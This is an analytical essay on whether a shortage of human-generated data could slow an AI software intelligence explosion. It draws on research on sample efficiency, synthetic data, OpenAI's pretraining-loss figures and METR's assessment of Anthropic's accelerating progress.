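Patel, whom Davidson thanked for comments on the post, has moved closer to Davidson's view. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to debates and to AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. He thinks AI research is such a field, so his new forecast depends on the checks remaining reliable as AI improves.

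A reader commenting on the Forethought post raises a more specific objection to the paradigm tax, and thinks there is a good chance that an explosion would be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with the latest techniques, and a new technique has only a few results to learn from. An AI that needed thousands of results to develop good judgement would always be learning to work with methods it had already replaced.

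The objection is strongest for research that requires very large experiments. If a company could complete only six full-scale training runs a year and changed its main technique every six months, it would get three full-scale results for each technique. Smaller experiments would add many more results, but some methods behave differently at scale. Under these conditions, the paradigm tax could prevent the explosion from starting, rather than slow it once it began.

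Davidson's post partly answers this question. He expects AI to reach parity with human researchers while still learning inefficiently, because it can compensate with constant testing and a lot of thinking, and because people can handle the tasks with the least data. That explains how AI could match people using the methods they already know. The explanation is less convincing once those methods start changing every few months, since full-scale tests stay expensive and people need time to catch up. The reader also doubts that reaching human-level learning efficiency would by itself make progress accelerate, even if it brought a large jump in ability.

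## Would a learner that needs less data remove the limit?

A learner as data-efficient as a person would remove much of the limit, because people have already written far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Davidson expects automated researchers to build such a learner during a software intelligence explosion. But today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes, and the best recent experiments with scarce text cut the amount needed by a factor of only two to about 20. Even a perfect learner would need data, and for some kinds of work nobody has recorded anything useful.

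### The 20-hour driver

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Companies have trained self-driving systems on data from billions of miles. At 30 miles an hour, one billion miles takes about 33 million hours, or about 1.7 million times as long as the teenager's practice.

That comparison leaves out everything the teenager learned before getting into the car. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, much of it spent finding out how objects move and what other people tend to do. Counting all of it as driving practice reduces the ratio from 1.7 million to about 360. Patel makes a similar allowance and still finds at least a 1,000-fold gap.

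The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons like this one. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game, disguising its keys, ladders and monsters so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish a game that normally took them less than two. Most of the same changes barely affected a learning program on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used those cues.

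Evolution might have given people a head start too. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a pretrained model. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes (it is less than 1 gigabyte at two bits per letter), while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue. He also doubts that the amount children see and hear explains much, since people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else.

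Byrnes replies differently in the comments on the LessWrong post. He argues that if childhood explained the teenager's success, a company could let an AI spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then give it 30 hours in a car. He says no known algorithm could learn to drive that way. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could match human drivers after about two years of real driving.

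How much data each further skill takes matters more to the question of a fixed data supply than how people acquired their general knowledge. AI companies can reuse pretraining text for every new generation, so they need new human data only for training after pretraining. Patel says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas each new skill for a model takes examples and explanations from at least hundreds of experts. Neither childhood nor evolution explains that difference. But his evidence is mostly data suppliers' job listings, which show how much expert work companies buy, not how little would be enough.

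### Getting more out of the same text

Researchers measure sample efficiency by comparison. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. They choose an ordinary training method as a reference, measure how its error falls as it gets more data, and work out how much data it would need to match the new method. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses this curve for ordinary training with unlimited compute, where *D* is billions of tokens of real text:

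prediction error = 1.30 ÷ *D*^0.23 + 1.89

The ordinary method reaches an error of about 3.77 with 200 million tokens. Suppose a new method reaches 3.17 with the same text. The ordinary method would need a little over a billion tokens to match that, so the new one is about five times as data-efficient.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* reached roughly this figure by repeating the text 8 to 16 times, raising the penalty on large parameter values to as much as 30 times the standard level, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Averaging helps because each model seems to learn different features of the text. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

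The AI lab behind Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain after a few weeks of work, also by averaging several models.

| Experiment | Real text used | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, one model | 200 million tokens | 2.1x |
| Same study, five models averaged | 200 million tokens | 3.75x |
| Same study, projected to unlimited compute | 200 million tokens | 5.2x |
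| Q Labs, several models averaged | 100 million tokens | 10x |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, further training in mathematics | About 4 billion tokens | 17.5x |

The last gain is probably too high. It comes from comparing eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, with one model trained on 73 billion tokens using another team's settings. Changing the batch size alone, the amount of text a model processes before each update, produced over a third of the improvement on the smaller dataset. Better settings might have improved the larger run too.

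Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take five separate tenfold gains, and these gains can't simply be multiplied together, since most of them rely on averaging models. Making models bigger won't close the gap either. In the Chinchilla scaling law, roughly half of a well-balanced model's avoidable error comes from its limited size and half from limited data. Patel calculates that an infinitely large model, which would eliminate the first half, would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

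Most of these methods also use more compute to make up for having less data. The Chinchilla rule would pair Q Labs' 100 million tokens with a model of about 5 million parameters, but Q Labs used 18 billion parameters. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't train on trillions of tokens that way, but it could reserve the compute-heavy methods for small sets of valuable expert data. If each of the eight mathematics models made four passes over its 4 billion tokens, they would process 128 billion tokens, less than twice as many as the run they beat. The company also wouldn't have to keep running all eight. In a smaller test, a single model trained partly on text from an eight-model group kept 83% of the group's advantage.

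### Have models become more sample-efficient?

AI has become more compute-efficient, but nobody knows whether the leading models learn more from each piece of data than they did five years ago. The usual measures of progress, such as those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, can't show this because they also count gains from better data. Davidson writes in his Forethought post that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, so he is unsure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people. Patel suspects that progress has come mostly from broader and better data.

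Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the weak record is a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid improvement. But developers had little reason to use data efficiently while they could get more text. Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that the data used to train language models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Before then, researchers who worked with small datasets already averaged models and penalised large parameters. These techniques still brought large gains in 2025, which suggests that recent developers had neglected sample efficiency and that automated researchers might find more easy improvements.

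Signs of this also appear outside ordinary text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 visual puzzles, each with a different rule. The model solved 44% of a public test set after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. However, it can do nothing except these puzzles, and it solved only 7% of a harder set.

### Learning without retraining

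Davidson also expects large improvements in learning within the context window, the material a model can take into account at one time. A model can often follow a new pattern after seeing a few examples there, with no change to its parameters. This already takes far less data than training from scratch, but it doesn't yet work over the months a person might spend learning a job. Davidson thinks learning over such long periods would require models to build up their notes as internal numerical "thoughts" instead of words, which is called neuralese.

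In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models consult their training data again by looking up passages from standard datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this helped as much as training with about five times the compute. The models had therefore missed a lot of useful information in the text during training. But looking up a fact is easier than learning a skill, so the result is only weak evidence on whether a model could learn research taste from a few examples in its context window.

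### Practising on invented data

Davidson's third hope is that AI will turn a little real data into a lot of practice. He measures sample efficiency by the amount of real-world data needed, so a model that is given one sales call and then practices on a thousand simulated variations has used one example. Byrnes objects to this way of counting when people compare AI with the brain. If AlphaZero could have learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and then played the other 40 million in simulation, he would still consider the 40 million important. Davidson's count is more useful for judging a shortage of human data, because simulated practice takes compute but no human work.

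*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested a simple version of this idea. A model with 300 million parameters generated text, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original data. The new model's error was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the first model. By the formula above, training on about 1.5 times as much real text would give the same improvement.

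Generating more text from the same source gradually stops helping. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested repetition and paraphrasing in models with up to 600 million parameters and found that the benefit of both levels off, and does so sooner for larger models. Better ways of generating the text may delay the plateau. The "megadocs" paper reports that its synthetic documents helped models predict long Python files and Wikipedia articles better than rewording did, with less sign of levelling off.

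### A new kind of learner

If deep learning can't match human sample efficiency, Davidson expects AI companies to run a massive parallel search for a method that can. Investors are already funding human researchers to look for one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab, which aims to train AI with less data and compute, raised $1 billion in October 2026, less than a year after its founding.

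AI agents have not yet shown that they could run such a search. The AI company Prime Intellect had several of the leading models of mid-2026 do research without internet access, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Their best results combined ingredients similar to those in published papers. In a test by Epoch AI, models also failed to match a training method that people had recently developed. Flapping Airplanes' researchers can learn from a few experiments because they are people. An AI would have to discover human-level sample efficiency without already having it, so it would need many more attempts.

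### Would the new method work outside the data centre?

If the search succeeds, automated researchers will probably have developed the new learner on code, mathematics and simulated tasks, and sceptics doubt that it would work as well in a hospital or on a building site. Davidson replies that they are confusing trained networks with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning procedure to master both games. Engineers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

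Learning methods developed on small models can also work on much larger ones. METR (2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. One technique from the contest, the Muon optimiser, has since been used to train models such as Kimi K2.

These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero learned Go by playing enormous numbers of games, as it had with chess. Robotics is a more worrying case. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will be trained like language models, first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex,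 open-ended tasks with one.

Techniques that save data on one task don't always work on another, even a closely related one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the stronger penalty on large parameters doubled data efficiency for models trained from scratch, but it didn't help with the further training in mathematics. Averaging models helped with both.

Davidson's distinction is also less clear for learning in the context window. A network acquires that learning procedure in training, so the procedure could be as narrow as any other trained skill. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) compared ordinary training methods, which are general but need a lot of data, with small networks that had learned how to learn. Those networks needed little data, but only within a particular domain. Today's language models are much broader than those networks. Davidson recognises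 that learning in the context window is an in-between case and thinks it may take architectural changes as large as the transformer.

He also points to human evolution, which produced a brain that can do algebra without ever selecting for that ability. He argues that AI companies should find it easier to produce a learner that generalizes, because they can measure transfer to new tasks and select for it. They could develop a learner on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it masters World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and an old government IT system. If it failed, they would revise it and try again.

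But evolution went in the opposite direction, shaping the brain in a messy physical world full of other people, and the brain then turned out to work on tidy problems such as algebra. A learner that works on tidy problems might not cope with a messy world. Davidson's proposed tests would reduce this risk but not remove it, because even a badly designed government IT system responds to the same input in much the same way each time, unlike a customer or a patient.

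Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without real problems to test them on. He notes that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. His objection is weaker for AI research, where the company works on real problems every day, than for skills such as running an election campaign, where the only real test is the election.

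### What self-driving cars suggest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a feedback loop in which better performance produced better data. This took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because a developer can't let cars crash a million times to learn from their mistakes. Each version had to be safe enough before the company could put it on more roads and collect the next batch of data.

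Narayanan and Kapoor blame the delay in this case on safety, not on a learning algorithm that failed to transfer, though sceptics often cite it as evidence that digital learning fails in the physical world. A learner that needed 20 hours of practice instead of millions would have gone through the loop far fewer times.

The maker of a self-driving system that learned from less data would still have to show that it was safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, the system would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before its maker could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. Learning from less data doesn't reduce that number, because the miles are needed for testing rather than training. Simulation can do some of the testing, but only if the simulator models rare accidents realistically.

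In another of their cases, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. A more sample-efficient learner would have found the same misleading clue in fewer records. Only use in real hospitals, or someone who understood how the records came about, could have exposed the problem.

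### A thousand people for four months

After an explosion, AI companies would still need examples of ordinary jobs before AI could take over that work. Davidson estimates that they could collect 300 years' worth of experience in four months if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras.

A thousand people working for four months do add up to about 333 working years. At 40 hours a week, they would record about 690,000 hours, or 79 years of continuous footage. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, the recordings would contain about 1.4 billion words, roughly as much text as the larger datasets in the experiments on scarce data. Today's methods couldn't teach a model a whole profession from so little data, so the estimate depends on the new learner being able to do so.

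It also treats 1,000 people's summers as equivalent to several long careers. Recordings of tax accountants from June to September would show little of the spring rush. A problem that comes up once in ten years of work would appear about 33 times, but one that comes up once in 1,000 years of work would have only a 28% chance of appearing at all. And no recording would be long enough to show how a decision turned out two years later.

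Many jobs don't have 1,000 people to record. If only 20 people in the world do a job, recording all of them for four months yields less than seven years of experience. Davidson accepts that AI would learn such roles more slowly, by shadowing one person as an apprentice does. Shadowing can't go faster than the person works, although copies of the AI could shadow people in thousands of roles at once.

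Companies might refuse to take part, because a widely sold AI trained on their methods would make those methods available to their competitors. Firms that sell AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson suggests that the AI developer could pay a company more, perhaps in shares, than it could ever earn by keeping its methods secret. Or the developer could train a private version of the AI that works only for that company.

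He also gives an example of how the first kind of deal could fail. Three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls something scarce and can keep $4 of the $5. Each company therefore does best by letting the other two sell, and the two sellers would be left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is.

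Private deals avoid that problem but reduce the amount of data. An insurer with 50 claims adjusters could supply about 17 years of experience in four months, not 300. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of fragmentation, partly because of privacy law, and think separate organisations will have to go through their own slow loops of trial and improvement. Davidson thinks companies could get round most legal barriers by training the AI on their own premises or having it remove confidential details, except perhaps in heavily regulated industries.

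He expects competition to overcome most of the remaining resistance, and guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That guess may be reasonable for work that thousands of people already do on computers. Reed's objection applies to work for which recordings don't exist and couldn't be made in advance. Nobody can record how customers respond to a product before it goes on sale, and in his words, "there is no Github for closing a Series B", the second large round of investment in a start-up. A camera could record such deals, but each one takes months and depends on investors' reactions to that particular company, so even a learner as good as a person would have to wait for them to happen.

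## Has a shortage of human data slowed AI progress so far?

Overall AI progress sped up in 2026, so a shortage of human data hasn't stopped it, though it may have slowed some parts. OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text between 2023 and 2025, as one would expect if text had run short. But Anthropic's models kept improving over those years, and OpenAI's improved very quickly afterwards. Neither company has published enough to show whether new data, better algorithms or larger training runs caused these improvements.

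### The forecast that text would run out

The best-known forecast of a text shortage comes from a 2024 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated that the stock of usable, human-written public text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for developers training on the rest more than once. If training sets kept growing as they had been, the largest would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

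OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can only guess how close they are to running out of human data. Training compute is one clue. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

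Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, only 6% of the estimated stock. But companies often train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends, because they are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that companies use up to 100 times the recommended amount of text for a model's size. At that extreme, a run with the same compute would use about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock. If training sets keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, a company that follows the rule would need the entire stock in about three years, and one that exceeds it 100-fold would need it in about seven months.

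This forecast mainly concerns the years before a software intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would have much less reason to use more text.

### OpenAI's flat years and sudden fall

A text shortage should show up first in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads part of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that averaging these losses over all the tokens gives the log-perplexity.

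OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in November 2026. They cover 13 base models, which are models that have only been through pretraining. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should compare their models this way and use the results to set shared safety standards.

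GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the later model about 47%.

Almost all of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Cotra and Denain calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the slower rate and about eight and a half months at the faster rate.

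The sevenfold difference between these rates depends on how one draws the trend lines. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range for the difference as roughly four to ten times. Even the low end is surprising, because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

### Was the flat period a text shortage?

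Anthropic's results are the best evidence against a general text shortage between 2023 and 2025. Techkoll, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies tested their models on different data, so their loss levels can't be compared directly, but the trends are still informative. Both companies could train on the same public web, so if it had run out of useful text, Anthropic's progress should have stalled too. Anthropic might have avoided a shortage with better private or synthetic data, but OpenAI could have afforded such data too.

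OpenAI also seems to have had trouble increasing the size of its training runs. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, loss would have stayed flat however much text was available.

OpenAI's models got better at other things even though their pretraining loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising afterwards, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

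Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much AI could improve if a text shortage stopped pretraining loss from falling. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on the index from its release date and its base model's loss. At any given loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best reasoning models with downloadable weights gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss.

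If the same were true of the leading companies, a complete stop in pretraining progress would cut their overall pace by about half, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them. The result also comes from a period when companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which needs human data too, in the form of tasks and graders. The 52% therefore covers progress that can continue without better text prediction, but some of that progress may still need new human work.

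OpenAI's flat loss fits two explanations equally well: a shortage of good web text, which Davidson thinks held back progress in 2025, and a failure to scale up training runs. Anthropic's steady improvement makes the failure to scale up more likely in OpenAI's case.

### Is the measure reliable?

Some of the flat period and the later fall may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries this kind of artefact explains the chart's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible.

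One possible cause is a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would contain slightly more text and be harder to guess, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress in 2024. That would weaken the evidence for a text shortage in those years and make the speed-up in 2026 look less dramatic, but it wouldn't explain the fall itself unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

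The test set also consists entirely of code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code, so their loss could have fallen more on code than on other text. Ivanov measured the loss of the 19 models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models finished training. The three measures rose and fell together, and his results changed little depending on which one he used. Nobody has done the same for OpenAI's models, so the objection still stands, though it looks weaker.

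The speed-up in loss also doesn't show up in general measures of capability, as neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changed pace in early 2026. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from reasoning for longer, which they do by producing more tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores can rise because models use those tokens better, even if their base models haven't improved.

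If this hypothesis is right, better reasoning drove OpenAI's progress during the flat years, and better pretraining contributed more in 2026. One source of progress would have replaced another with little change in the overall pace. That would support the view that companies can work around a data shortage, though METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

### Why did loss fall in 2026?

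AI agents may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better training methods. Pachocki expects that the company could make a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the recent series in mathematics.

gw's post explains the fall without invoking any help from AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared in about March 2026, just after METR's trend lines bend. In this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied ideas its researchers had accumulated, and then used spare compute to scale up several times over the next five or six months. gw isn't certain of this, but argues that it should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

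If researchers had been finding ideas at a steady pace but not using them, that backlog would eventually run out, and loss should go back to falling at about its earlier rate. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by about 0.15 over roughly three and a half years, or 0.043 a year, much more slowly than in 2026. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, it would be hard to attribute the fall to old ideas.

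Larger runs might explain part of the fall too. OpenAI's chart plots the models by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. If the newest models used far more compute, the fall would be weaker evidence of better methods, but the extra compute would also show that OpenAI had enough data to make a much larger run worthwhile.

New data is the explanation that matters most for this question. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from fairly boring work, such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI might also have bought text that was never on the public web, or generated a large amount of its own. Patel and Han warn that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data can't expand the supply of text effectively, although they have no particular reason to think it can't. If OpenAI achieved the fall mostly with synthetic text,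 that would be strong evidence against a human data limit in pretraining, whereas a fall due to newly purchased human text would show how much progress still depends on people.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A backlog at OpenAI alone wouldn't explain this, but AI assistance could have helped both companies. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, so larger training runs are probably not the main cause at Anthropic. But if he counts better data as algorithmic progress, as forecasters usually do, his statement doesn't settle how much data contributed.

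The companies already hold most of the records that would distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation for the fall in loss | Records that would test it | What it would imply about human data |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Who or what proposed and tested each improvement | Automated research can already make up for slow growth in human data, at least in pretraining |
| A backlog of human research | When researchers first tested each idea in the new models | Little, since the fall would be a one-time gain |
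| Larger training runs | The compute used for each model on the chart | OpenAI had enough data for larger runs |
| New or synthetic data | The source of each part of the training set, and the loss of an old recipe trained on the new data | The limit is weak if AI wrote the new text, and still strong if people did |
| Measurement artefacts | Loss per character on several kinds of text | None |

Training each recipe on each dataset, as Patel and Han did with public ones, would separate the effects of algorithms and data fairly cleanly. Separating the effect of AI assistance from that of a backlog of ideas would be harder. For example, an AI agent might have written the code for an idea that a researcher had in 2024 and that might otherwise have waited another year.

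### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's assessment of Anthropic uses benchmark scores, so it covers more than pretraining. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

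Their main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate drops when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Redactions make it difficult for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. METR writes that even with full access to the redacted evidence, its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

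Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That counts against one of the explanations Todd favored in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* When discussing Anthropic's unusually large Mythos model, Todd thought chance or a one-time increase in compute was more plausible than AI making the company's researchers far more productive.

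METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A severe shortage of human data would be such a bottleneck, and a team working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks might well have heard about it. But neither Lorica nor Bot Mutiny lists training data or spending on experts among the evidence METR reviewed, though METR may have discussed data in the interviews or the redacted passages. The published finding is therefore only weak evidence that the company has all the human data it needs.

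In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the doubled pace at Anthropic may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, as an earlier speed-up at OpenAI did. He points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled, so each company has had one speed-up of similar size.

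Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the part of this argument about 2024. It found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, although it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fits a combination of a jump when Mythos arrived and growth about 1.63 times as fast afterward. The jump could come from a better model, and the faster growth from Anthropic's researchers using that model in their work.

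If AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, automated research is already producing gains faster than we would expect from the supply of human examples, and those gains could compound. If reinforcement learning caused it, Anthropic found a better way to use tasks that can be checked automatically. That could raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising, and the faster progress would last only while the company could find or generate suitable tasks.

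Davidson reads METR's report as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion because better models supplied extra research labour. This matters for the data question because Anthropic obtained that labour without first recording everything its researchers know.

### What one fast year can show

Rapid progress rules out a severe shortage of the human data that companies needed in 2026. It doesn't show that a milder shortage had no effect, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been with more data. If AI assistance would have made Anthropic improve 2.5 times as fast, but a shortage of good training tasks reduced that to twice as fast, METR would have measured the same doubling.

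No one has tested what happens when the supply of human data stops growing. AI companies spent billions of dollars on data in 2026, and people kept writing, checking and correcting material for them. A company could run a small version of the test by no longer buying expert data for one area, such as financial modelling, while automated researchers kept working on that area. If models still improved as fast there as in similar areas, that would be better evidence about whether progress depends on new human data than another year of rapid progress in which companies kept buying it.

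A finite stock can also run out with little warning. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year and use up all the available text this year, they used 40% of it last year and 16% the year before. Progress in those years would have looked healthy. Davidson expects difficulties once AI surpasses its best human examples, and these would come later still.

The published speed-ups are also mostly in areas where human data matters least. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April study, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, also tests programming but gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there didn't accelerate, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement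 learning on working under such limits. If so, rapid progress depends on companies training on the right kind of task, even where programs can check the answers.

In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to include more work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. A shortage of human examples is only one possible cause of these results, as it is of the poor research judgement found in other tests. Repeating the same tasks with each new generation of models would show whether judgement is improving more slowly than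 programming. A widening gap would be an early sign of a data limit, which averages dominated by mathematics and code would be slow to reveal.
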